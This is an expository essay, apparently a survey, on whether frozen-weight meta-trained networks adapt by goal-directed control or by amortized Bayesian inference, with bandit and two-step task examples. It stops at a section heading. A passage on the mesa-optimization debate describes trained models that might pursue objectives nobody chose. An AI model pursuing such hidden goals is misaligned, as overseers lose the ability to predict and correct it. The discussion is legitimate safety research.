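# Whether fast in-context adaptation is agency or amortized inference

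## What the terms mean and what is in dispute

In-context adaptation is improvement at a new task by a neural network whose weights no longer change. Weights are the numerical connection strengths that are set in training, and in most machine learning, all the learning happens by changing them. In-context adaptation instead relies on memory or context, which is the record of what the system has observed, done and received as reward since the task began. Researchers agree that this happens and broadly agree on how to produce it, but they disagree about what it is. Some interpret it as flexible, goal-directed control. Others think the network infers which task it faces and runs a policy already learned in training.

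*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives a toy example in which a network steers a simulated robot that starts each attempt at the center of a circle. An unmarked spot on the circle's edge yields reward. On the first attempt, the robot may spend nearly all its time searching the edge, but by the third it goes straight to the spot. If an experimenter moves the spot and clears the network's memory, the robot again searches at first and goes straight to the spot on later attempts, while the network's weights stay the same. A standard learning algorithm starting from scratch on one of these tasks might need hundreds of thousands of steps.

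Memory alone is not enough to qualify. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, propose a counterfactual check: hold the present observation fixed, swap the preceding history, and see whether the action changes in the direction the new history supports. A network fails if it ignores its history, however well it performs, or if its actions change without increasing its reward.

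### Two loops of learning

The robot can improve quickly because of slow training beforehand. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives numerical rewards, and changes so as to collect more of them. Its policy is the rule that determines what it does next from what it has observed. (The field calls any such system an "agent", but this usage doesn't settle whether the system has agency in the sense at issue here.) Meta-training applies reinforcement learning to many tasks, so that a single network learns to adapt to a task without being told what it is. The tasks come from a task distribution, which is a set of tasks and the probability of drawing each one. For the robot, the tasks could be all the positions of the spot on the edge, each equally likely.

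One standard training method is RL² ("Fast RL via Slow RL"). The training program draws a task and resets the network's memory. The network then plays several episodes of that task, which together make up a trial, and keeps its memory between episodes. At every step it receives the current state, its previous action and the resulting reward, uses them to update its memory, and selects an action. The training algorithm adjusts the weights only after a batch of trials, to increase the reward earned over a whole trial. The process then repeats with new tasks.

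The outer loop changes the network's weights slowly, across many tasks, while the inner loop changes its memory at every step within one task. When meta-training ends, only the inner loop continues. In RL², the memory is the internal state of a recurrent network, which feeds its own activity back into itself at each step. In many later systems, the memory is a transformer's context window, which holds the history that the transformer reads.

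The training objective, the quantity that the outer loop maximizes, is the expected return over tasks:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p(M)}\left[\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p(\tau\mid M,\theta)}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{HT}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]\right]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, M for a task drawn from the distribution p(M), and τ for a trial of H episodes with T steps each. The reward at step t is r_t, and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The formula gives the total discounted reward the network earns in a trial that it starts with an empty memory, averaged over tasks and trials.

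The formula has no term for exploring or learning, but both help increase reward because the network does not receive M as an input. For example, suppose that the spot lies at one of eight points, that the robot can visit one point per episode, and that a trial has three episodes, with one unit of reward for each success and no discounting. A robot that always visits the same point collects an average of 3/8 of a unit per trial. A robot that visits a new point every episode, even after finding the spot, gathers far more information but also averages 3/8. A robot that searches until it finds the spot and then keeps returning to it collects three units if its first guess is right, two if its second is, and one if its third is, for an average of 6/8. Identifying the task increases reward only if the robot acts on what it has learned, so maximizing J favors weights that make the network do both.

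How much exploration is worthwhile depends on which rewards are counted. Beck and colleagues point out that some applications leave the early episodes out of the sum, so low rewards from risky exploration in those episodes don't reduce the score. The formula above counts every step, so exploration has to lead to enough later reward to make up for any reward lost while exploring. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain more generally in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that training hides the identity of the task, so the network has to use past experience to do better. The policy that scores highest on J is the Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest expected reward given the task distribution as a prior. The next section discusses this result.

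### Paying for inference in advance

Inference means using evidence to work out something hidden, and each new case can require its own long calculation. Amortized inference instead uses computation once, during training, to learn a mapping that then immediately gives an approximate answer for each new case. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, used the term for algorithms that do computation upfront so that later queries run fast. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, applied it to human reasoning, where a person can store the answer to one question and reuse it to answer a later one.

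*The Thalamus as a Blackboard for Perception and Planning* uses the example of a car's navigation system to explain how the brain might plan movements. A system that recorded its routes would do the full spatial planning on the first journey, then something much simpler on later journeys over the same route.

The recording device is an extreme case because it helps only with journeys it has already stored. Trained mappings are usually less limited, and *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* notes that amortized inference can generalize to new inputs, which makes it more than a look-up table. But amortization loses some accuracy. *Everything Is Prediction* defines the amortization gap as the extra loss from using one shared mapping for every case instead of solving each case separately.

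"Amortized" does not mean "unchanging", and much confusion starts there. *Everything Is Prediction* separates amortization, which spreads cost across problems, from sequential inference, which updates an answer as evidence arrives within a single problem. A system can do both. Take a coin of unknown bias, an example that Ortega and colleagues work through. If every bias is equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule gives the probability of heads on the next toss as

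$$P(\text{heads})=\frac{n_H+1}{t+2}$$

after t tosses of which n_H came up heads. Three heads in four tosses give 4/6. Deriving the formula takes an integral over all possible biases, but using it takes only two running counts. The prediction still moves with every toss. A network that has met many coins in meta-training can end up in the same position: its memory carries something equivalent to the counts, and its weights something equivalent to the formula. In this sense Ortega and colleagues call the Bayesian update pre-computed. For combinations of input and memory that never occurred in training, they add, accuracy depends on how well the network generalizes.

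Carry this over from predicting to acting and the result is a compiled policy: a fixed rule from experience to action, worked out during training and only executed afterwards. Part of what it does is task inference, which means working out from experience which task one is in. Run and Ding write the combination as

$$\pi(a\mid o,C_t)=\int \pi^{*}_{\xi}(a\mid o)\;p(\xi\mid C_t)\,d\xi$$

where o is the current observation, C_t the context so far, ξ the hidden task, and π*_ξ the best policy for someone who already knows that the task is ξ. The system blends these expert policies, giving each a weight equal to the probability that its task is the real one. This is a helpful picture, but it is not quite the Bayes-optimal policy. Put a signpost near the robot's starting point that reveals where the spot is. An expert who already knows the spot never walks to the signpost, so no blend of such experts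 does either. The Bayes-optimal policy does, whenever the detour costs less than the search it saves. A compiled policy can approximate that one too. A deliberate-looking detour to gather information is therefore no evidence against the amortized reading.

### Direct and amortized optimization

The same idea applies to choosing what is best as well as to inferring what is true. The AI researcher Beren Millidge distinguishes direct from amortized optimization. A direct optimizer computes a good action now, for the situation in front of it. The standard case is a chess program that unrolls a tree of moves and replies, builds that tree afresh for each move, and picks the most promising branch. An amortized optimizer has learned a mapping from situations to good actions and simply applies it. If U(x, a) is the worth of action a in situation x, the contrast is between

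$$a(x)=\arg\max_{a}\,U(x,a)\quad\text{(solved anew for each }x)$$

and

$$\varphi^{*}=\arg\max_{\varphi}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[U(x,f_{\varphi}(x))\right],\quad a(x)=f_{\varphi^{*}}(x)\quad\text{(solved once, then applied)}$$

with f a network and φ its weights. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, presents the second approach as a general technique for settings where similar problems keep recurring. Its attraction is speed, which can exceed that of conventional methods by many orders of magnitude.

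Many systems combine the two, using a learned mapping to propose a few good moves and a search to examine them. The distinction is harder to apply to meta-trained networks. Meta-training is a way of finding φ, so every meta-trained network is amortized in the sense of how it was produced. But the learned function might itself compare the consequences of several actions each time it runs, so calling a network amortized in this sense leaves open what it computes. Millidge allows that, for some problems, the best available mapping to good actions may be one that searches.

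### Goal-directed control

The rival reading takes its central term from the psychology of animal learning. In *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, Dolan and Dayan (2013) call behavior goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of how an action relates to its consequences and aims at a consequence the subject wants at the moment of choice. Habitual behavior, by contrast, has been reinforced by past reward and continues whatever its outcome is worth now. A person who goes to the kitchen because there is coffee there, and stops going after the third cup because they no longer want any, meets both criteria for goal-directed behavior, but a person who keeps going and pouring after they have stopped wanting coffee does not.

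*Hierarchical Action Control* defines control as goal-directed when behavior depends on both what an action leads to and how much that outcome is currently valued. An experimenter can test for both kinds of sensitivity without referring to wanting, so the definition applies to a network as readily as to a rat.

The criteria for goal-directed control concern behavior, whereas decision-time planning is a mechanism. It means choosing an action by computing and comparing the consequences of alternatives at the moment of choice. Planning is one way to achieve goal-directed control, and Dolan and Dayan link the two closely. The training objective is different from both. Training keeps whatever weights earned reward. If a red lamp had always stood beside the rewarding spot, a network that steered toward red lamps would have scored just as well as one that steered toward reward, so the objective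 could not have distinguished between them.

### The two readings

On the control reading, a network that goes from failure to success in three attempts is learning about its situation and using what it learns to guide its actions. Its weights stay fixed while the process that runs on them changes. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026) says that adaptation with frozen weights suggests an internal reinforcement-learning process within the forward pass, the computation from a network's input to its output. Defenders of this reading can add that an ability's origin does not settle what the ability is. Evolution produced the human capacity to learn before any individual used it, yet few people conclude from this that humans have no goals.

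On the amortized reading, the network acquires its ability to adapt in training, before the task begins. At run time it infers which task it faces and executes a policy compiled in training. Its apparent learning is like updating two counts and applying the coin formula, and nothing in this process has to weigh outcomes against a goal. Some researchers describe their own systems this way. *TabQL* (2026), for example, uses a pretrained model to estimate from context how much reward each action will bring, and presents this method as an instance of amortized optimization. Run and Ding take an intermediate position. They accept that the amortized description fits many systems, but warn against dismissing in-context reinforcement learning as static imitation, since a fixed network can still apply an update-like rule to its context.

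Both readings predict that the robot will improve. They also predict exploration, memory and changes of course on tasks from the training distribution, because the Bayes-optimal policy shows all of these where they help. Success on such tasks, however fast, therefore cannot show which reading is correct. The two might differ in what they predict about behavior off-distribution, the response to a changed goal, and the internal computation.

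A task is off-distribution when it had zero or very low probability in meta-training. *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021) uses the strict version, in which the task has zero probability in training and a positive probability at test. A compiled policy should treat a strange task as if it were a familiar one. For example, if the rewarding spot is inside the circle, the robot keeps going round the edge. A system with more general control should search more widely once its usual search has failed. Beck and colleagues regard off-distribution tasks as a hard generalization problem for RL², whereas methods that keep adjusting weights in the new task can, under specific conditions, still learn it. The test is imperfect because amortized mappings generalize to some extent, so success on a mildly new task proves little, and because humans also fail at tasks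 that are strange enough.

To test the response to a changed goal, the experimenter changes what an outcome is worth and leaves the rest of the world as it is. Suppose the robot has found two spots, one with a large reward and one with a small reward, and a signal now announces that their values have swapped. Under goal-directed control, the robot should immediately use its memory of the layout to head for the other spot. A compiled policy can be relied on to switch only if its training covered changes of that kind. Training on many changing goals will produce a compiled policy that copes with them, so the experimenter can distinguish the two only with a kind of change absent from training. The change in value must also be strong enough. In research on human habits, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that a weak reduction in an outcome's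 value can make goal-directed actions look like habits.

If a network plans at decision time, some of its internal activity should represent the results of actions it has not yet taken, and changing that activity should change its choice. A simple compiled policy needs only a summary of the past and a mapping from that summary to an action. Behavior alone cannot show which kind of computation is happening, since a large enough table could reproduce any finite record of choices. Finding such activity would not necessarily refute the amortized reading. Ortega and colleagues argue that a slow learner with enough data and computation can acquire "an entire reasoning procedure" as well as a model of its environment. If that procedure is a planner, the two readings are compatible and describe the same network at different levels, since training built the planner in advance and the network uses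 it to plan at decision time.

This dispute affects whether an AI system should be classed as a tool or an agent. A tool, roughly, does what its makers prepared it to do, while an agent pursues outcomes and finds new means when the old ones fail. A frozen network that masters an unfamiliar task in minutes looks like an agent on the control reading and like a tool prepared for an unusually wide range of tasks on the amortized reading. Which reading is right affects how well the network's behavior in training predicts its behavior elsewhere.

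## Learning to play a two-armed bandit

Bandit problems are among the simplest tasks on which a network with frozen weights can adapt, and for some of them mathematicians know the best possible policy. Researchers can therefore compare a trained network with a compiled policy whose every entry they can inspect. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A player faces several arms that pay out at different rates, doesn't know the rates, and has a limited number of pulls. Each pull may bring a reward and gives some evidence about the arm. The player can exploit, by pulling the arm that looks best so far, or explore, by pulling another arm in case it is better.

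### Two pulls

Suppose a player has two arms and two pulls. The player knows that the first arm pays one unit with probability 0.55. The second arm's payout rate is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, so it pays 0.5 on average. A player with only one pull should choose the first arm.

With two pulls, staying on the known arm earns 1.10 on average. A player who starts with the unknown arm expects only 0.5 from the first pull but can use the result. By the coin formula from the previous section, a win raises the estimate of that arm to 2/3, so the player pulls it again. A loss lowers the estimate to 1/3, so the player moves to the known arm. The average total is

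$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac12\cdot 0.55\approx 1.108$$

which is slightly better than 1.10. Exploring pays here only if it comes first. Taking the known arm and then the unknown one earns 1.05, because the evidence arrives when there are no pulls left to use it on.

The winning policy has three rules: start with the unknown arm, stay with it if it gives a reward, and switch if it doesn't. A machine could look up these rules in a table, without calculating anything during play, and it would still give up a little immediate reward to try the uncertain arm and switch after a failure.

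The same arithmetic shows that with two pulls, the unknown arm is worth trying first whenever the known arm's payout rate is below 5/9, or about 0.556. With three pulls the threshold rises to 13/22, about 0.591, because there are more pulls left in which to use what the first one reveals. The statistician John Gittins generalized this kind of threshold. An arm's Gittins index is the payout rate a known arm would need for a player to be indifferent between the two, and his policy is to pull the arm with the highest index. This is exactly optimal for independent arms when play goes on forever and later rewards count for less. For games of fixed length it is a close approximation.

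### Twenty pulls

Now both arms are unknown, with every payout rate equally likely for each, and the player has 20 pulls. Every pull has four possible results (a win or a loss on either arm), which gives about 367 billion different histories at which the player might have to choose. The order of wins and losses doesn't help the player estimate the payout rates, so the player needs only four numbers, the counts of wins and losses on each arm. Before the last pull these add up to at most 19, which allows 8,855 combinations. A table with one entry for each combination therefore holds the entire optimal policy.

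To fill in the table, one works backward from the last pull. Write c for the four counts, and w_a and l_a for the wins and losses on arm a. The value of pulling arm a is

$$Q_a(c)=p_a\,\bigl[1+V(c+\text{win on }a)\bigr]+(1-p_a)\,V(c+\text{loss on }a),\qquad p_a=\frac{w_a+1}{w_a+l_a+2}$$

where V(c) is the larger of the two Q values, or zero when no pulls remain. A computer fills in the table almost instantly.

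Some of the table's entries look like curiosity. In a six-pull version of the game, suppose that one arm has two wins and two losses, the other is untouched, and two pulls remain. Both arms have an estimated payout rate of one half, but the table selects the untouched arm. Pulling it first yields an average of 1.083 units over the two pulls, against 1.036 for pulling the familiar arm first, because one result changes the estimate for an untouched arm much more.

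Building the table means comparing the consequences of alternatives at every step. Playing from it means updating four counts and looking up an entry. This is the amortized reading in its purest form. (Whether the table could still count as an agent depends on the definition of agency, which a later section takes up.)

### Why training should find the same policy

A meta-trained network receives neither the table nor the formula behind it, but Ortega, Wang and colleagues explained in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* why training should still lead to the same policy.

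The argument is easiest to see for prediction. If 600 arms have payout rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each is pulled twice, the first pull pays in about 300 cases, and in about 200 of those the second pull pays too. A network trained to predict the second result after a first win does best by giving a 2/3 chance of another win, which matches Bayes' rule. It never has to calculate an integral over payout rates, because 2/3 is already how often a second win follows a first in the training tasks.

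In general, suppose that training penalizes a predictor π by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each observation. After a history h, the average penalty over all the tasks that could have produced h is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi(x\mid h)\right]=H(P_h)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P_h\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid h)\right),\qquad P_h(x)=\int p(x\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid h)\,d\theta$$

where θ is the hidden task. The first term, H, is unavoidable uncertainty, which the network cannot affect. The second measures the distance between the network's prediction and the Bayesian one. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. Minimizing the penalty therefore pushes the network toward the Bayesian prediction after every history that occurs in training.

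Rewards work the same way. The table's formula computes the average reward that follows an action after a given history, taken over the training tasks that could have produced that history. Weights that maximize the training objective J must therefore produce actions as good as the table's.

This result is about the best possible network. To match it, an actual network needs enough memory to track the counts, and its training has to converge.

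### Comparing trained networks with the optimum

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested whether networks reach the optimal solution in practice, using 14 small tasks for which that solution is known. In ten of them, the network predicted the next observation from a coin, a three-sided die or a continuous distribution with unknown parameters. The other four were two-armed bandits, two with win-or-lose rewards and two with rewards drawn from a bell curve. Each episode lasted 20 steps. The team trained ten recurrent networks per task, for 10 million steps on prediction and 100 million on bandits.

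For the prediction tasks, they gave the network and the exact Bayesian predictor the same observations and measured how much their predictions differed. Several bandit policies can be equally good, so for bandits they instead compared the network's reward with that of a player following Gittins indices. By the end of training, the differences were almost zero. Separate training runs varied early on and then converged on the same behavior. Networks that could see only a short window of recent steps did much worse, which is consistent with the requirement for enough memory.

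Quite different internal processes could produce matching behavior, so the team also compared internal states. They borrowed a test from theoretical computer science in which one machine simulates another if a fixed translation turns every state of the second into a state of the first, with the same transitions and outputs. The optimal player's state is a short list of statistics, such as the win and loss counts. The network's state is a memory of 64 numbers in the prediction tasks and 512 in the bandits.

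The researchers first reduced the network's memory to its two to four main directions of variation, as many as the optimal player's statistics required. These captured 88% to 97% of the variation in the trained networks. They then fitted a small network on 500 episodes to convert one player's state into the other's, and tested it on 500 new ones. Given the converted state, the second player's rule should produce the same output as the first's.

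Translating the network's states into the optimal player's statistics worked very well, and the optimal rule, applied to the translated statistics, reproduced what the network did. The reverse translation was less reliable, and Mikulik and colleagues suspect this is because the networks store more information than the task requires. For instance, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but may leave a network in two different states, in which case no single network state corresponds to those counts.

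A control result limits what the internal comparison can show. In the bandit tasks, the states of untrained networks often translated about as well as those of trained ones. The team's explanation is that a large recurrent network with random weights tends to map every history to a distinct state, from which a translator can recover the counts. Finding the counts in a network's memory is therefore weak evidence that the network uses them. The match in outputs is better evidence, because the untrained networks' outputs did not match.

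Even a perfect match would not show how the network gets from its counts to an action, because the test covers only the network's memory and output. A network could pass by using something like a table lookup or by working through the possible results of each pull.

The networks also kept working beyond the length of their training episodes. The published comparison extends to 30 steps, but during peer review the team ran networks for up to 1,000 steps and found that they generalized surprisingly well. The team took this to suggest that the networks had learned a general update rule, though it could not explain the mechanism. A table built for 20 steps has no entry for step 21, so these runs count against rote storage of training situations. They do not count against a compiled policy in the broader sense, because "add one to the right count" is also a fixed rule and works at any length.

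### Training on the wrong kind of bandit

Changing the relationship between the arms is a harder test than lengthening episodes of the same task. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) ran this test in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, one of the first studies of this training method.

The researchers began with two independent arms and 100 pulls per episode. The network received its last action, its last reward and the number of the current pull. After 20,000 training episodes, they froze the weights and tested the network on new arms. It did better than two standard bandit algorithms, UCB and Thompson sampling, but somewhat worse than Gittins indices. UCB gives a bonus to arms it has rarely tried. Thompson sampling draws a possible task at random, weighted by how probable the evidence makes it, then acts as if that task were the real one. When the researchers removed the reward input,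 the network's performance fell to chance. The results are averages for the best five of 100 training configurations, so they don't show how well the method usually works.

Next, the researchers linked the arms so that their payout rates always added up to 100%. The two arms paid out 90% and 10% of the time in the "easy" version, 75% and 25% in the "medium" version, and 60% and 40% in the "hard" version. In a fourth, "uniform" version, the first arm's rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. They trained networks on each of these four versions and on independent arms, then tested every network on all five.

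Networks trained on linked arms beat those trained on independent arms when the test arms were linked, but did worse when the test arms were independent. Among the linked versions, networks trained on easy or medium arms did well on uniform arms, and they matched or slightly beat networks trained on hard arms when tested on hard arms. Networks trained on hard arms transferred poorly.

Wang and colleagues are right to count the successful transfer as generalization beyond the exact training distribution, but linking the arms makes it less impressive than it sounds. When the rates add up to 1, a win on the first arm and a loss on the second carry the same information. The best policy needs only a tally that goes up by one for either of those results and down by one for the opposite results. The player pulls the first arm when the tally is positive and the second when it is negative. Both arms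 are equally informative, so there is no reason to explore. This policy is optimal for all four linked versions, and only the confidence differs. Each upward point multiplies the odds that the first arm is better by 9 on easy arms, 3 on medium arms and 1.5 on hard ones. A network that learned the tally on easy arms would already have the right policy for hard arms.

The tally also explains why the player has trouble with independent arms. Suppose one arm pays 70% of the time and the other 90%, and the player starts with a win on the 70% arm. The tally then tends to rise, and there is a 4 in 7 chance that it never returns to zero and the player never tries the better arm. If both arms pay badly, losses keep pushing the player back and forth between them.

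A statistician who saw both arms pay well over half the time would soon drop the assumption that their rates add up to 1. The networks had 100 pulls to do the same, but their training still reduced their reward. The amortized reading predicts this kind of loss on off-distribution tasks. The result doesn't settle the dispute, since Wang and colleagues measured lost reward without examining how the networks chose between the arms.

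Two other experiments in the paper produced behavior that looks more deliberate. In the first, each episode allowed five pulls on eleven arms. One of the first ten arms held a prize and paid 5 units per pull, while the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, and the amount revealed which arm held the prize. A player who searches the ten candidates earns 11 units on average. A player who gives up some immediate reward to pull the informative arm first, then goes straight to the prize, earns 20.55. The trained network used this second strategy. Thompson sampling never would, because it acts as if the prize's location were known, and a player who knew the location would gain nothing from the clue. The expert in the previous section ignores the signpost for the same reason.

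In the second experiment, the payout rates changed quickly in some episodes and slowly in others. The network had no direct information about the speed. It gave more weight to recent rewards when the rates changed quickly, as it should, since old evidence then goes out of date sooner. In effect, it adjusted its own learning rate. This is also task inference, because the speed of change is part of the hidden task.

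### A dispute over emergent learning

Results like these led to an argument in 2020 on an online forum for AI alignment research. Adam Scholl reported on an interview with Matt Botvinick, who led neuroscience research at DeepMind, about a 2018 paper by much of the same team. In Botvinick's account, the researchers had trained a recurrent network on a series of related tasks, and a second learning algorithm that no one had designed emerged inside it. The conditions seemed very general: a system with memory, training by reinforcement learning, and a sequence of similar tasks. Scholl was struck that the network kept improving after its weights were frozen, and that its learning rate came to differ sharply from that of the algorithm that trained it.

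Scholl took this as a fairly clear case of mesa-optimization. Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the term, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself does optimization, and that its objective may differ from the one used to train it. If such models emerge easily, developers could end up with systems that pursue goals nobody chose.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the finding followed from elementary reinforcement-learning theory. In a bandit problem, the player can't see which arm is best, so any good policy has to depend on past rewards. A training method that finds good policies will therefore find one that first explores and then exploits. Shah compared this with a network that plays the video game Pong and moves the paddle according to the ball's position. Both networks respond to what they have observed, which nobody finds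 surprising in the case of Pong.

Shah did not object to calling the result a learned learning algorithm, but did object to treating it as news about mesa-optimization. If the term means that the network's weights encode a search, the experiments gave almost no evidence for it, because they examined behavior, and a network can behave well by memorizing what good behavior looks like. If the term means only that a policy improves without weight changes, every capable system will qualify, so the result was not a discovery.

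Scholl answered that researchers who knew the theory well had described their results in the same way. OpenAI's RL² paper, for example, says that the trained network acts as the learning algorithm. RL² had also learned to navigate mazes, and Scholl found it hard to see how a network could do that quickly and reliably without something worth calling search. Scholl also cited a test from neuroscience, discussed in the next section, that seemed to show planning. Shah replied that if "search" is that broad, any generally intelligent system is a mesa-optimizer by definition, and no experiment can make that claim more or less likely.

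Shah is right about bandits, because playing from the 8,855-entry table produces exploration, improvement and changes of course without any search during play. Hubinger, whose concept was at stake, agreed that the results were not evidence about internal structure. Scholl's point about mazes has more force, though, because behavior can rule out some mechanisms when there are too many possible situations to store. The 1,000-step runs are a small example, since they rule out a plain table but don't distinguish a general counting rule from a search.

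Another participant suggested that the network might be following a simple heuristic, such as usually picking the option that had recently given the most reward. The writer Gwern Branwen answered that such heuristics perform worse than the optimal strategy, and that these networks perform amortized Bayesian inference, with internal activity that tracks the statistics an optimal player needs. The comparisons by Mikulik and colleagues largely support this for small tasks.

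Branwen traced the idea to Duff's doctoral thesis, *Optimal learning* (2002), which treats learning under uncertainty as a planning problem. Each "hyper-state" combines the state of the world with the learner's current information, such as the four counts in the bandit. In the passage Branwen quoted, Duff says the method can be thought of as "an offline computation of an online, adaptive machine" and compares it to compiling an optimal learning strategy and then loading it into an agent. Both sides can use this description, because the computation happens in advance, as the amortized reading holds, but it produces an adaptive machine with a strategy for learning.

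The argument led Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, to distinguish search from control inside a trained network. A searcher generates possible actions, evaluates them and picks one. A controller steers toward a result by responding to its circumstances, as a thermostat does, without considering alternatives. Demski at first thought controllers might be less worrying, since they don't plan around obstacles, but doubted that this would hold for a controller that could learn. A network that runs a reinforcement-learning procedure in its memory might find new and clever behavior without searching in this narrow sense. Others questioned whether the distinction is fundamental, since a good enough set of control rules could approximate the results of a search.

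Participants also distinguished locating a task from learning one. A network locates a task when it can already act well in many environments and only has to identify which one it is in, whereas it learns a task when experience gives it a new ability. Bandits are a clear case of locating a task. Some participants thought that the language model GPT-3, when shown a few sums, was also more likely to have recognized that the text called for arithmetic than to have learned arithmetic from the examples.

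Demski used the weather to show how the line blurs. Suppose that rain always comes in pairs of days. A predictor that has learned this will expect more rain after one wet day, which looks like learning from a single example. Let the length of wet spells vary, then let the pattern itself drift over the months, and a good predictor has to adapt in more and more ways. At some point it resembles a general-purpose learner, though no single step made it one. Shah also saw a continuous range, more like warm and hot water than water and ice. (A later section looks at experiments on how many training tasks it takes before networks stop merely recognizing tasks.)

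Where a system falls on this range matters for safety. If a network only locates tasks, its training limits what it can do, so testers can hope to survey its abilities in advance. A network that learns new tasks may acquire abilities that nobody tested. But even a pure locator can surprise its makers if they misjudge which features it uses to tell tasks apart. Demski decided that the bandit results were only slight evidence that such inner learners will be common, but still came to think from the whole discussion that problems with them were likely.

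### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

When a system learns by watching an expert who knows more than it does, predicting well and acting well require different calculations, though so far both have seemed to follow from the same Bayesian one. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how with a very small example.

One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns that the expert opens each box half the time, and that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. The model predicts the recordings as well as possible. Once the expert reaches for box 1, the model can assign probability 1 to the prize being there.

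When the model chooses a box itself, without being told where the prize is, it picks box 1 with probability one half, and this choice becomes part of its history. It learned from the recordings that an opened box always has the prize, so it now predicts with certainty that it will win. It would make the same prediction after picking box 2, but its true chance of winning is one half either way. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion and suggest that language models are prone to it too. A chatbot that happens to generate the sentence "Cheeseburgers are on the menu" may then treat it as information about the menu.

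The cause is a hidden factor, the location of the prize, that influenced the expert's actions but not the model's. The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which the mathematics of causation writes with a "do" operator. For a hidden task θ, an action a and its result o, the two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

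The first is right when someone who knows θ chose the action. The second is right when the model chose it. The second leaves out the middle factor, the probability that the expert would have chosen that action, because a model can learn about the task from the results of its actions but not from the fact that it took them.

The error can do damage in a bandit. The medium arms in Wang and colleagues' experiment pay 75% and 25% of the time. Suppose an expert knows which arm is better but pulls the worse one by mistake a tenth of the time. A model trained to imitate this expert pulls the first arm and gets nothing. The loss should cut the odds that this arm is the better one to a third of what they were. But the model also treats its own pull as the expert's, which multiplies the odds by nine, so overall they triple. Each further loss on that arm triples them again, so the model grows more confident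 in a bad arm as it keeps losing.

The same imitation model learns well if it updates only on the results of its actions. It then performs Thompson sampling, which means it draws a task and acts as the expert would in that task. Under broad conditions, its policy converges to the expert's.

The problem also disappears when the model can see everything relevant that the expert saw, or when its observations are rich enough to identify the task. Training can also prevent it if the model chooses its own actions and is shown what the expert would have done in its place. Networks trained by reinforcement learning, such as those in the bandit experiments, similarly avoid it because they choose their own actions during training without knowing the task. Their choices therefore carry no hidden information about the task, and only the rewards help to identify it.

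A predictor can therefore predict recordings perfectly and still fail when it acts, so accurate prediction of an expert's behavior is poor evidence of control. Control requires keeping actions separate from evidence, but this takes neither planning nor a goal. The bandit table meets this requirement because its four counts record each arm's outcomes and give no weight to the decision to pull it.

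## The two-step task and the appearance of planning

In a bandit problem, a choice leads directly to its payout. The two-step task puts a chance event between the choice and the payout, so a player benefits from knowing where each action tends to lead. Neuroscientists use the task to tell planning from habit, and Scholl cited a trained network's behavior on it as a sign that the network plans.

### How the task works

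Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced the two-step task in 2011. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) explain its logic in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* On each trial, a person picks one of two options and then arrives in one of two end states. Each option leads to its usual end state 70% of the time and, through a rare transition, to the other 30% of the time. In the end state, the person makes a second choice, which may bring a reward. The chances of reward drift slowly, so the person has to keep learning.

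Suppose someone picks the first option, arrives by a rare transition in the end state that usually follows the second option, and gets a reward. A model-free learner keeps a running value for each action and raises it after a reward, but stores nothing about where actions lead, so it will tend to pick the first option again. A model-based learner plans by predicting where each action leads, so it will tend to switch to the second option, which is more likely to lead back to the rewarded end state.

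Researchers therefore measure the "stay probability", which is how often a player repeats the first choice after each combination of transition and outcome. For a model-free learner, only the reward should matter. For a planner, a reward should make staying more likely after a common transition and less likely after a rare one. People usually show a mixture, which researchers describe with a weight w between 0 and 1:

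$$Q(a)=w\,Q_{\text{model-based}}(a)+(1-w)\,Q_{\text{model-free}}(a)$$

A person whose choices fit best with w close to 1 counts as mostly a planner. The method is still standard. For example, *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses this mixture as a baseline. But the fit can only estimate the relative weight of the two strategies in the formula. If a person uses a third strategy, w will still fall between 0 and 1.

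### A frozen network with the planning pattern

Wang and colleagues gave a recurrent network a simplified version of the task in the same paper as their bandit experiments. From the starting state, the first action led to state 2 with probability 0.75 and to state 3 with probability 0.25. The second action had the opposite odds. One of these two states paid out 90% of the time and the other 10%. Each episode had ten trials. The better state changed at random between episodes, but the transition probabilities stayed the same.

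The team trained the network with a model-free algorithm, which never builds a model of the environment. They then froze the weights and measured stay probabilities. The network showed the pattern expected of a planner, without the usual mixture of planning and model-free behavior. As in the bandit tasks, its performance fell to chance without the reward input.

Model-free training had produced a planner by the usual standards of neuroscience. Wang and colleagues called this surprising, but warned that the pattern could have another explanation.

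### A fixed rule that makes the same choices

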